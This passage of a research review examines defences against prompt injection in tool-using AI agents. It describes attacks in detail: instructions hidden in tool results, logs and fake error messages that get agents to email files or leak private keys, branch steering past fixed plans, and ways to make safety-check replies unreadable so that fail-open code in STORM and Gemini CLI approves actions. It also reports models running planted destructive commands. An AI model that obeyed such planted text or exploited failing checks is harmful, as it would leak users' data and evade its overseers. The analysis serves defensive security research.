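The success rate of attacks depends heavily on how much the program rewrites. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when the program only turned JSON into sentences, and none succeeded when it also removed direct address.

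He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. The other defences in the same test failed in 25–82% of cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. Looking something up can seem like a reasonable step in many tasks, so the attacker only had to hint that more information was available there.

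In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar test, but when a call fails it, they clean the suspicious response and let the agent continue with its task. No attack succeeded in their AgentDojo tests with three models, and the false-alarm rate on harmless tasks was 2–5%.

### Attack success, finished tasks and cost

The table shows results on AgentDojo with and without each defence. The Qwen figures come from Yu and colleagues, the GPT-4o-mini figures from Wen and colleagues, and the Gemini figures from He and colleagues. Each group chose its own attacks, so only rows with the same model are comparable.

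| Defence | Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Result Parsing, both steps | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% | Three or more extra model calls per tool call |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% | 4.0 times the tokens |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.0% | 63.5% → 30.0% | 7.4 times the tokens |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 38.0% | 14.4 times the running time |
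| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times the running time |

AttriGuard's apparent gain in completed tasks is nine tasks out of 92. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, it completed five fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without it, so the defence probably doesn't make agents more capable in general.

The CaMeL figures come from developers of competing defences, who may not have tuned it as carefully as their own. But others found the same weaknesses. In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended agent completed 82.7% of ordinary tasks, while an agent using CaMeL completed fewer than half. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or add a prompt, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

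*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of CaMeL's failures to the privileged model having to plan without seeing any data. Sometimes a task needs an extra step that becomes apparent only after a tool has replied. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add that step unless its program already allows for it. The privileged model also has to know the form of each reply in advance, so the researchers added descriptions of the return values to every tool.

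Obvious mistakes can also go undetected under a fixed plan. In some of the tests, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The program that had requested the data continued as if it had received the right data.

Stronger models plan better and lose fewer completed tasks under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These models also need less protection from familiar attacks. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, all 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Using CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would therefore have reduced task completion without stopping any additional attacks in that benchmark.

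The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is therefore to defend against attackers that adapt to it, as Gray Swan's Shade does. There is less evidence about adaptive attackers. According to *RATION* (2026), earlier tests of this kind have mostly used simpler benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

### How attackers get around a fixed plan

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when agents call each other. In one test with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, the coordinator summarised the result, and the third agent sent the message. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

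The first two agents kept to their programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treats requests as coming from a trusted user, so it followed the instruction in the summary and added the email to its program.

In the larger benchmark, this route accounted for every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL, although such attacks were rare: 0.5% with GPT-4.1, 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none with the other three models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents can include tool results in their requests to each other, a single tool with untrusted output is enough to break control-flow integrity for the group. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it, but it lowered task completion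 on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

*The LLMbda Calculus* identified a fault in CaMeL's tags that Multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose a program sets `bank_changed` to false, then changes it to true if the supplier's notes mention a new bank. If the notes don't mention one, the variable stays false and can keep its trusted tag, even though the notes determined its value. A policy that relies on the tag could then let untrusted data through.

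An attacker can also work within the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduces branch steering, in which false data makes a program take the branch an attacker prefers. If the invoice program switched to a new account whenever `bank_changed` was true, a thief who could edit the notes could trigger the switch just by mentioning a new bank, and the agent would make no call outside its plan.

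*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate websites. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan, so fixing the plan gave little protection. The researchers designed the benchmark around this weakness, so these rates don't indicate how often such attacks would work in ordinary use.

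Their defence, COBRA, also fixes which sites, tools and values each branch may use. It blocked every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on harmless tasks. But fixing the plan in advance still reduced the number of tasks completed. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% with COBRA.

### A valid account number that belongs to a thief

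Suppose a thief steals a password for the supplier's portal and replaces the account number in the record with his own. His account is real, so the number has the right length and correct check digits. The record contains no instructions.

- Tool Result Parsing extracts the number, because the agent needs an account number.
- In AgentSys, the worker returns the number in the field that the main agent requested.
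- CaMeL follows its program and correctly tags the number as coming from the supplier API.
- AttriGuard finds the same payment in both copies of the context, because both contain the thief's number.

All four defences have worked as designed without detecting a problem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit with a similar example, in which a false email address for a doctor causes a payment to go to a thief without any unauthorised tool call.

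Only a source that the thief doesn't control, such as the bank-data service, can expose the false account number. If that service is down, paying would let unverified data determine where the money goes. The agent may show the number to a clerk but shouldn't use it in a payment call.

Provenance tracking can enforce this rule. For example, a policy could let the payment tool accept an account number only from the company's own payment records or after a completed match. But a tag records where a value came from, and a reliable source can still be wrong. If the company marks everything from the supplier API as trusted, the thief's account number will be tagged as trusted too.

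COBRA prompts the user for any security-critical value that neither the original request nor an authorised source can supply. Zingrillo and colleagues tested its handling of trusted values with 33 attacks, of which 55% succeeded with the protection off and none with it on. But COBRA can only check values that appear in a request, so it can't reliably confirm what the user will pay if a checkout request lists item numbers but no total.

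False data can also cause harm through a person. AttriGuard doesn't try to stop attacks that change only the agent's written answer. If the agent tells a clerk that the supplier has a new account and the clerk pays it by hand, the thief gets the money without the agent making any tool call.

### Tasks that require following returned text

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in returned text. An agent resolving a support ticket may need to follow the steps in it, and a coding agent may need to follow a setup guide. CaMeL's privileged model would have to write the program for resolving the ticket without reading the ticket.

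Attribution doesn't help much here either. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the user's request supports every item on the list, including the attacker's. He and colleagues therefore excluded such cases from their tests, along with attacks that only change the agent's written answer. The two groups made up 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, so AttriGuard's 0% doesn't cover them.

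Supporters of the view can reply that a user can approve the steps. The agent treats the ticket as information and lists the actions the ticket calls for. The user removes any that look wrong and approves the rest, which then become part of the user's request. A system like CaMeL can write its program from the approved list. He and colleagues suggest a similar confirmation for calls that AttriGuard flags, because AttriGuard sometimes blocks legitimate calls in long tasks.

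The user has to approve specific actions, not the ticket as a whole, because a step such as "follow the instructions on the linked page" would let a page the user hasn't read direct the agent. Someone could also edit the ticket after the approval. COBRA addresses this problem for tool and website descriptions by storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the approved text, and asking for approval again if the text changes. A program could do the same with a ticket.

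Approval also takes the user's time, and someone who sees too many requests may stop reading them. Asking once per ticket interrupts the user less than asking after every response, but the user still needs to know enough to judge each step. Suppose a ticket from a supplier asks the company to record a new account number, pay an overdue invoice and confirm by email. A clerk can check whether the invoice is overdue and see that the email is harmless. The ticket doesn't show who owns the new account, so the clerk would have to phone the supplier before approving that step.

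## Do error messages carry more authority than ordinary results?

An error message often contains steps that an agent has good reason to follow. If a bank-data service rejects an account number because it contains spaces, developers want the agent to remove the spaces and call again. A model might therefore obey an instruction that appears to fix an error, even if it would ignore the same instruction in a supplier's notes. Patel and Pai call this "implicit authority" and tested it in *VATS*. If they are right, an attacker who controls a tool is more likely to succeed by making the tool appear to fail. The studies so far disagree, partly because none of them compares error messages and ordinary results on equal terms.

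### A calculator with a false error

Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, demonstrated this kind of attack in May 2025 with a calculator tool. The model calls the tool to add two numbers. The tool returns what looks like an error instead of the sum, with a request for the contents of a private key file. The model reads the file with another tool and repeats the call, putting the contents in a spare argument. The calculator tool then returns the correct sum, so the user sees nothing wrong.

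The attack depends on the retry, because the second call carries the stolen data out. Agents routinely retry failed calls, so the second call alone wouldn't look suspicious in a log. Kosman recommends monitoring for unexpected calls to other tools immediately after an error. For example, an agent should never need to read a key file after a tool that adds two numbers returns an error.

Kosman gives no success rates and didn't try the same request in an ordinary result, so we can't tell from the demonstration whether the false error made any difference.

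### Advice in genuine errors

Anthropic's guide for tool authors recommends error messages that suggest specific improvements, as Xu and Wu (2026) note in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. Xu and Wu also examined 3,001 error messages in the source code of 150 popular MCP servers and found that 949 included instructions for what the caller should do next.

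Agent frameworks also encourage recovery, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several features for this. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what to change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers add text to the context after a failed call.

### The VATS experiment

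In a study published in June 2026, Patel and Pai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder as a developer's assistant with five tools and a neutral system prompt. The attacker controlled one tool. Its replies contained an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address, the only forbidden action in the study.

The instruction was in a successful result in some trials and in an error message in others. Patel and Pai generated variants of one error message. They changed the type of error, the phrasing, the signs of official status, the position of the instruction, the technical detail and the urgency, and had a language model reword the text.

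| Where the instruction was | Average compliance across the four models |
|---|---|
| Successful result | 16.7% |
| First version of the error message | 50% |
| Best variant of the error message for each model | 100% |

Averaged over error variants, compliance ranged from 23% for GPT-5.5 to 67% for GLM-5.1. The position of the instruction mattered most, and instructions in the middle of the error report worked best. Patel and Pai conclude that putting an instruction in an error message triples its success rate.

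### Where the increase comes from

Average compliance rose from 16.7% to 50%, but only two of the four models complied more often. Qwen3-Coder followed the instruction in successful results 67% of the time, which accounts for the whole 16.7% average, so the other three models must never have complied. With the first error message, Qwen3-Coder fell to 0%, two of the others rose to 100%, and the fourth stayed at 0%.

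An average over so few models depends heavily on which ones are included. Without Qwen3-Coder, the averages would have been 0% for successful results and 67% for errors, a much stronger result than the published one. Without one of the two models that went up, they would have been 22% and 33%. Two models moved in the predicted direction and one moved the other way, which could easily happen by chance.

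The 100% figure has a different problem, which is that Patel and Pai searched for the most effective error message but not the most effective successful result. Wording can matter a great deal in successful results too. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) put several wordings of the same instruction into ordinary tool results and tested each on GPT-4o-mini in 20 scenarios. A plain request worked 25% of the time, and one that assigned the model a new role worked 75% of the time.

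Rashidi compared each wording only with the study's standard one, which succeeded 60% of the time, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The gap between the least and most successful wordings, 5 successes in 20 against 15 in 20, is harder to attribute to chance (p of about 0.004 on Fisher's exact test), although picking out the extremes afterwards makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If wording alone can triple the success rate of an ordinary result, Patel and Pai's search may have found better wording rather than an effect specific to error messages.

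### The models' written reasoning

Patel and Pai also looked for implicit authority in the reasoning that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before acting. They presented five messages that had already worked on at least one model, each as both a structured error object and plain text. Each model received each message three times in each form, for 15 trials per form.

GLM-5.1 described the instruction as a necessary step in 53% of its trials with the structured error and in none with the plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused when its reasoning mentioned a possible attack. When it complied, it treated the email as part of the repair and didn't mention safety in its reasoning. Patel and Pai suggest that errors put models into a "corrective reasoning mode" in which they skip their usual caution, but they call this explanation speculative.

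This comparison is closer than the main experiment's because the wording stayed the same, but the plain text still described an error. GLM-5.1 called it an error message in its reasoning, and Gemini cited a rate limit in the one plain-text trial where it complied. The experiment therefore tests only whether a structured format makes an error more persuasive, not whether errors are more persuasive than ordinary results. Choosing messages that had already worked as structured errors also favours that format.

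### Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex

The same kind of message failed when Patel and Pai tried it on two finished coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. They credit the software around the models. Gemini CLI flagged the message as an attempt to extract data and searched the code with its own built-in tool, so it could finish the task without repairing the broken tool. In Codex, a file of standing project instructions kept the model from carrying out the false repair.

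*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) provides separate evidence that standing instructions help. Shah asked eight models to investigate faults in cloud systems and planted harmful commands in the logs, presented as fixes. When the system prompt allowed the models to fix problems, they ran the planted command between 0% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86% of the time (Llama 3.3 70B). With instructions to report their findings without applying fixes, seven of the eight ran it less than 2% of the time, but Llama still ran it 30% of the time. Tests that use a neutral system prompt, as *VATS* does, may therefore overstate the danger to a product with well-chosen instructions, though a company that builds its own agent may start with an equally neutral prompt.

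### Repair instructions without a failed call

Shah's experiment also separates a failed call from an instruction presented as a repair, which *VATS* combines. The models in *LogJack* fetched the logs with calls that succeeded, and the errors in the logs concerned other systems, but the planted commands often worked anyway. This suggests that an instruction presented as a repair can persuade an agent even when its own call hasn't failed. Shah didn't test the same commands in text unrelated to errors, so the size of the effect of presenting them as repairs is unknown.

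Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, so attackers did not cause all of the compliance. These models may apply fixes too readily, regardless of who wrote them.

### Two larger benchmarks

*VATS* has one attack task, while two larger benchmarks cover many. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on several kinds of attack. Instructions in fake error messages succeeded 39% of the time on average, compared with 20% for instructions in retrieved data. This difference seems to support implicit authority, although tool results that pretended to come from the user succeeded more often than either, at 46%.

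Whether agents followed false errors more often than instructions in retrieved data also varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed 85% of the false errors and 75% of the instructions, whereas GPT-5 followed 1.3% and 30%. The tool worked in the retrieval cases, but in the false-error cases the agent had no working version, so following the error was its only apparent way to finish the task. An agent with another way to finish, such as Gemini CLI's built-in search, has less reason to attempt a repair.

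The second benchmark comes from *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which placed instructions in 272 ordinary return values and 150 error messages. In contrast to the first benchmark, both models followed the instructions in ordinary return values more often when there was no defence. This was no longer true with most of the defences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

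| Defence | Qwen3-max, ordinary result | Qwen3-max, error | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary result | Gemini 2.5 Pro, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 48.7 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 58.8 | 60.0 | 32.7 | 52.0 |
| Trained injection classifier | 7.7 | 32.7 | 9.9 | 28.7 |
| Fixed list of permitted tools | 0.4 | 43.3 | 13.6 | 18.7 |
| CaMeL | 30.5 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 0.0 |

With the classifier in place, attacks in error messages succeeded about three to four times as often as attacks in ordinary results. The two sets of cases used different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. CaMeL stopped every attack in an error message, probably because it fixes its plan before the error arrives. But in those cases it completed only 2.0% of users' tasks with Qwen3-max and 1.3% with Gemini.

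Shah found a similar weakness in commercial detectors. Google's Model Armor caught none of the 32 attacks hidden in logs, and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one. Both detected the same instructions when the log formatting was removed. Genuine logs and error reports are full of commands and recommended steps, so a planted instruction looks normal. Error messages may therefore be useful to attackers mainly because detectors miss the instructions hidden in them, even if models are no more likely to follow those instructions than ones in other text.

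### How models respond to harmless errors

If errors had special authority, models should also follow harmless advice in them. Xu and Wu tested this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, by making a tool call fail partway through a task and varying the error text. When the agent's own call was at fault, such as when it was missing a field, the text made little difference because the agent could see for itself what to change.

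Advice had a large effect when the agent couldn't see the cause for itself. After a login expired, agents recovered in 82% of trials if the error gave only the cause. When the error also recommended a terminal command, which these agents couldn't run, recovery fell to 45%. Most of the agents that failed stopped, although they had a tool for logging in. The drop was largest for GPT-6 Astra, from 75% to 6%.

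An attacker would probably do best to invent a problem that the agent can't check by looking at its own call, such as the expired login reported in the first error message in *VATS*. But Xu and Wu's error messages never told an agent to act against its user, so the models' willingness to accept a harmless suggestion doesn't show that they would email a company's files to a stranger. The study also didn't place the same advice in successful results for comparison.

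Woo and colleagues found that smaller open models often fail to act on errors. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases when the error was in the tool result. The same five models retried almost every time when the error was moved into the user's message as a note from the software.

In a second study, Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the context and put the same advice either in a new user message or in the tool result. The advice worked better in the user message for 10 of 13 models. Errors in tool results therefore seem to carry less authority than user messages in most of these models, which is the aim of the training described earlier. The study compared only different ways of delivering an error, so it can't be used to tell whether errors carry more authority than ordinary results.

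### Tests on newer models

Since *VATS*, developers have released models that are generally much better at resisting injected instructions. In November, Retinraj (2026, *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*) tested how six of them handled false repair advice: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. The agents had to send an invoice, open a ticket or charge a payment, and the first attempt timed out. The returned text recommended a harmful change, such as a different recipient or a new request key that would let the service charge twice.

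None of the models attempted an unauthorised action in 648 trials with hostile text (108 per model). If the trials were independent, zero in 108 would put the true rate for each model below 2.7% with 95% confidence. They weren't fully independent, because many shared templates. The users' instructions also specified exactly how to recover from a timeout, which left little opportunity to introduce a different action through the hostile text. Other GPT trials without that procedure produced no unauthorised actions either.

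Retinraj had no current model known to obey such messages, so the attacks may simply have been weak. This kind of attack did work in some older records, where Qwen2.5-Coder sent the invoice to the wrong recipient in all four attacked runs that had no check on its tool calls. Retinraj says the new results do not refute *VATS*, which used different tasks and selected its most effective messages.

Hostile error text may still stop an agent from finishing its work. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Luna correctly retried the missing action in 70 of 72 trials with a neutral error and 62 of 72 with a hostile one. The eight extra failures left an invoice, ticket or payment undone. The difference is uncertain because the trials shared templates, but failures like these might be enough for an attacker who only wants to delay a payment.

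### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to vary the status of the call separately from the wording of the instruction. The existing studies cover three of the four combinations:

| | Instruction presented as a repair | Instruction presented as an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Call fails | Patel and Pai's error messages | Not tested |
| Call succeeds | Shah's logs | Patel and Pai's successful results |

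The studies used different models and attacks, so their rates can't be compared directly across the table. A single study would have to test all four combinations with the same models, tools and forbidden actions. If errors have authority of their own, compliance should rise when the call fails, even if the wording stays the same. If only the wording matters, compliance should change with the wording but not with whether the call fails.

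Researchers would also have to put equal effort into finding the best message for each combination, then test the winners on new tasks. Otherwise luck can produce an impressive winner. Suppose someone tries 50 variants three times each, and every variant really works 40% of the time. Any one variant has a 6.4% chance of succeeding in all three trials, but the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4^3)^{50} \approx 0.96.$$

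The best variant would probably score 100% although it was no better than the rest.

More tasks need testing because *VATS* covered only one compromised tool and one forbidden action, sending an email the user never requested. Models might respond differently to an error message that only changed the account number in a payment.

Newer models would require many more trials because they rarely comply. If an error message still tripled compliance, but only from 1% to 3%, researchers would need about 760 independent trials with error messages and 760 with ordinary results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including an older model known to comply would help them rule out weak attacks as the reason for a result of zero.

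Scoring also has to be exact. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored 258 attack runs and found that 21.7% counted as successful if the agent only had to call the targeted tool, but only 1.2% did if the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. For the invoice agent, the looser rule would count every legitimate payment as a theft. The study also found a fault that had kept 39 of 43 planted instructions from reaching the model, so researchers should confirm that the model received the text before concluding that it resisted.

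## How often agent software turns a failed check into approval

Most agent programs reach their model through an API, so the model's reply is an API response and can fail like any other. Programs often use this reply to decide whether to allow an action. For example, a program may ask a second model whether a proposed command is safe and look for "yes" or "no" in the answer. If the program gets no usable answer, its own code determines whether the command runs.

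Google and Microsoft document that some of their hosted filters let text through when the filters fail. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (October 2026), Weng, Wang and colleagues examined agents' own code, covering 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A call site is a place where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply.

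### How to find a missing check

Reading code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a separate list of the rules each call site ought to enforce, which they call its expected contract. They used four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave each only part of the information:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the call site had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it.
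2. The second read only that description. It worked out how the call could go wrong and proposed rules to prevent this. It could include a rule only if it could give a concrete failure that would happen without it, and only if the rule rejected no legitimate reply.
3. The third read only the code and listed the rules that the program actually enforced.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

The second agent never saw the code because an analyst who reads a program first tends to overlook whatever its developer overlooked.

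Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments in total. Two of them labelled each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They reviewed most steps in full but only a sample of the two largest. They couldn't see the code either when they reviewed the expected rules.

A model wrote the rules, and other analysts might have chosen somewhat different ones. Reviewers may also accept a plausible rule that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so their high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the list was right. The first agent's descriptions could also have revealed some details of the code. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet rules by less than one percentage point.

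### Most call sites have checks, but few have all they need

The agents' programs fully met 37% of the 2,699 expected rules. The other 63% fell into four groups:

| Verdict | Share of expected rules | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 39% | The program enforces the rule only for some values, conditions or paths |
| Missing | 15% | Nothing in the code corresponds to the rule |
| Conflicting | 5% | The code permits what the rule forbids |
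| Misplaced | 4% | The program enforces the rule too late or too weakly |

Only 5.3% of call sites meet their whole expected contract, although 82% have checks both before and after the call. An auditor who only looked for checks would therefore miss many sites that fall short. Weng and colleagues call the gap between these two figures their central result.

The 5.3% sounds worse than the 63%, but it is mostly a consequence of it. If a program has a 37% chance of meeting each rule, and the chances are independent, it meets all the rules at a site with four of them only

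$$0.37^4 \approx 1.9\%$$

of the time. A site also fails the whole contract if it enforces three rules perfectly and the fourth on every path but one. The 63% is therefore the more informative figure, and the large "partial" group means that developers had usually thought of the right property but hadn't covered every case.

Rules about which replies the program may accept had the worst results, with 72% of the expected rules unmet. Developers write a lot of code for this stage, but much of it keeps the agent running. The study counted 557 rules that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that test whether a value belongs to a permitted list or range. So a reply can parse correctly and still name a tool that the program never offered.

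In the study, 48% of model outputs can affect which operations run or are themselves run as code. In 73% of those cases, only the program or another model uses the output, so a person is unlikely to notice a failure when it happens. Call sites with such outputs met their rules about as rarely as other call sites.

The figures describe open-source projects, each at one fixed version, and commercial agents with private code may be better or worse. JARVIS and STORM, which date from 2023 and 2024, supply 97 of the 496 call sites, while Codex supplies two, so a company choosing a coding agent today can't estimate an agent's risk from the average. Even the best of the 40 systems left a third of its expected rules unmet.

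### Counting the failures that become approvals

Weng and colleagues found 146 instances of what they call fail-open handling, in which a program that should reject an invalid reply instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. These occurred at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems.

This category includes more than failures that let an action proceed. In the study's example from JARVIS, a general-purpose agent, the program treats any reply without a "yes" as a decision not to call a tool. That default may be wrong, but it prevents an action. The study also found only 50 call sites where a model classifies or scores something to steer the program, so most of the 128 sites probably weren't permission checks.

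The count is narrower if it includes only conflicting verdicts, where the code permits what the rule forbids. Fail-open handling caused 57 of those 130 cases, or about 2% of all the expected rules. Some of the 57 may concern a bad summary rather than a forbidden action. Failed checks that become approvals therefore seem to make up a small share of the faults in agent software, but a single one can do a lot of harm if it disables the check that everything else depends on.

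### STORM approves anything that isn't "No"

STORM is a research system that writes long, Wikipedia-style articles. Before it starts, it asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to answer "Yes." or to answer "No" with a numbered reason. In simplified form, the code is:

```
try:
    reply = ask_model(topic)
    if reply.startswith("No"):
        return "rejected"
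except Exception:
    return "rejected"
return "approved"
```

The developer evidently thought about failure, because an exception leads to a rejection, but the last line approves every reply the code doesn't recognise.

| What comes back | Result |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approved |
| "No", with a reason | Rejected |
| "no", in lower case | Approved |
| A refusal, such as "I can't help with that" | Approved |
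| An empty string | Approved |
| A network error that raises an exception | Rejected |
| "Nothing wrong with this topic" | Rejected |

The refusal is the most worrying case because a model is most likely to refuse when the topic is bad. The last row is a mistake in the safe direction, caused by "Nothing" beginning with "No".

The invoice agent's first payment rule had the same fault, because it paid on any answer except "no match". A bank-data service rarely sends an unexpected answer, but a model can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways, so a default branch that ordinary software almost never reaches may run every day when a model supplies the answer. Approving only on "Yes." would fix the fault. In STORM, a wrong approval leads to an unsuitable article, but a developer could easily put the same few lines in front of a payment tool.

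### Gemini CLI's policy check

Gemini CLI has an optional check on tool calls. Before a call runs, the program asks a model whether it complies with a security policy, and the model must answer that the program should allow it, deny it or ask the user. If the tool has no policy, the model judges the call against an empty one. The program then handles the reply roughly like this:

```
request fails         -> ALLOW
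reply is empty        -> ALLOW
reply does not parse  -> ALLOW
reply parses          -> the model's verdict
```

In the full code, five of the six ways out of the check allow the call, and only a reply that parses can deny it. (The five aren't equally likely, and in normal use the program presumably takes the path with a verdict most of the time.)

Gemini CLI also has two later guards that block a call if a checker throws an exception. But the policy check turns each of its own failures into an ordinary ALLOW, which the guards treat as the model's approval. Deleting the code that handles a failed request would make the program safer, because the exception would then reach a guard that blocks the call. A team that reviewed only the guards would correctly conclude that they fail closed, but would miss that the agent as a whole fails open.

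How much this matters depends on how often the check returns no usable verdict. Outages are rare, but unreadable replies may be more common. In the PolicyGuard test, the main checking model failed to return valid JSON about 10% of the time, though two others never did. At that rate, a check that treated every unreadable reply as approval would let about one call in ten through without a verdict, and more than 99% of fifty-call tasks would include at least one such call.

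An attacker may also be able to make unreadable replies more common, because the checking model reads the proposed call, which may contain text the attacker wrote. Since the software here treats an unreadable reply as approval, that text would only have to make the reply unreadable. If the check failed closed, the text would have to make the model approve something harmful.

### Whether the two faults have been fixed

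The fault in STORM is probably still there, because its developers made no changes between 30 September 2025 and May 2026, according to beam's *Is stanford-oval/storm still actively maintained?* (2026), a page that tracks activity in open-source projects. Anyone who builds on STORM will probably have to correct the test themselves.

Gemini CLI's current behaviour is less clear because Google updates it often. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) summarises version 0.64.0, from 14 October, as a set of reliability fixes for things like file operations and cancellation, and doesn't mention the policy check. The Gemini CLI (2026) release notes from the summer describe other security work, including sandbox rules for macOS that deny by default. Neither source shows whether the check still allows a call when it fails. An operator who has switched the check on can find out by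 making the checking model unreachable and proposing a call that the policy forbids.

Google may not have received a report about the fault in Gemini CLI either. Weng and colleagues privately reported the faults they triggered in running systems, except those that need a non-default setting. Gemini CLI's policy check is off by default, so they probably left its fault out.

### An old weakness in ordinary software

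Software was failing open long before it used language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has had an entry for this weakness since 2008. The entry, *CWE-636*, describes a product that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary. It cites Saltzer and Schroeder, whose principle of fail-safe defaults would prevent this.

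MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally uses a table of machine locations to send each message only to its intended machine. If an attacker floods the switch with false addresses, the table overflows and the switch may start sending every message to every machine, including the attacker's. Users still receive their messages, so they have no reason to complain.

According to MITRE, the usual motive is to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. That seems to fit Gemini CLI, because someone had to write each of the several branches that end in ALLOW. STORM looks more like a mistake, since its developer made it reject the topic on the one kind of failure they foresaw. A developer will probably fix a mistake once a reviewer points it out, but one who chose to keep the agent running has to be persuaded that the check is worth an interruption.

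The problem has recently become more prominent. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) added a tenth category, A10:2025, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which names failing open along with poor error handling and logical errors. (This list covers web applications and is separate from OWASP's API list.) The category groups 24 weaknesses from the CWE catalogue. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists them, and several would be familiar to anyone who has debugged an agent:

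- an unchecked return value, as when a program asks for a verdict and never reads it
- an unexpected status code or return value, such as a refusal where the code expects "Yes." or "No"
- a missing default case, where nobody has written a branch for the third answer

None of this establishes how common failing open is. OWASP had data on over 2.8 million applications, but it acknowledges that such data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically. A tester has to make one of a program's internal checks fail to see whether it fails open, and a scanner sending requests from outside often can't do that. MITRE noted in 2008 that design faults of this kind rarely become public because they are hard to fix. Weng and colleagues avoided both problems by reading the code.

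### Which gaps an attacker could use

A gap in the code can cause harm only if a bad reply can get through it to something that acts on the reply. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps by hand and ruled out 83% of them. Many of these arose before there was any reply, and in other cases a later check stopped the bad value. That left 290 gaps through which an attacker, or a model's own mistake, could cause harm. In 114 of them, enforcing the missing rule would have stopped or narrowed the attack.

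They grouped the 114 gaps into 60 mechanisms, because one fix can close several gaps, and tried to trigger each mechanism in the real software. They triggered 38. Two of these needed no model reply, and the other 36 worked with DeepSeek's V4 Flash in place of whatever model each agent normally uses. Of the 22 that never triggered, 15 failed because the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the bad value. Another model might have produced it, or might have refused in some of the 36 cases that worked, so the 38 isn't a success rate for any agent in normal use.

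In some tests, a check worked but the program ignored its result. Skyvern, an agent that operates websites, has a policy engine that denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. The attack succeeded in four of five runs, and in the fifth the model flagged the link.

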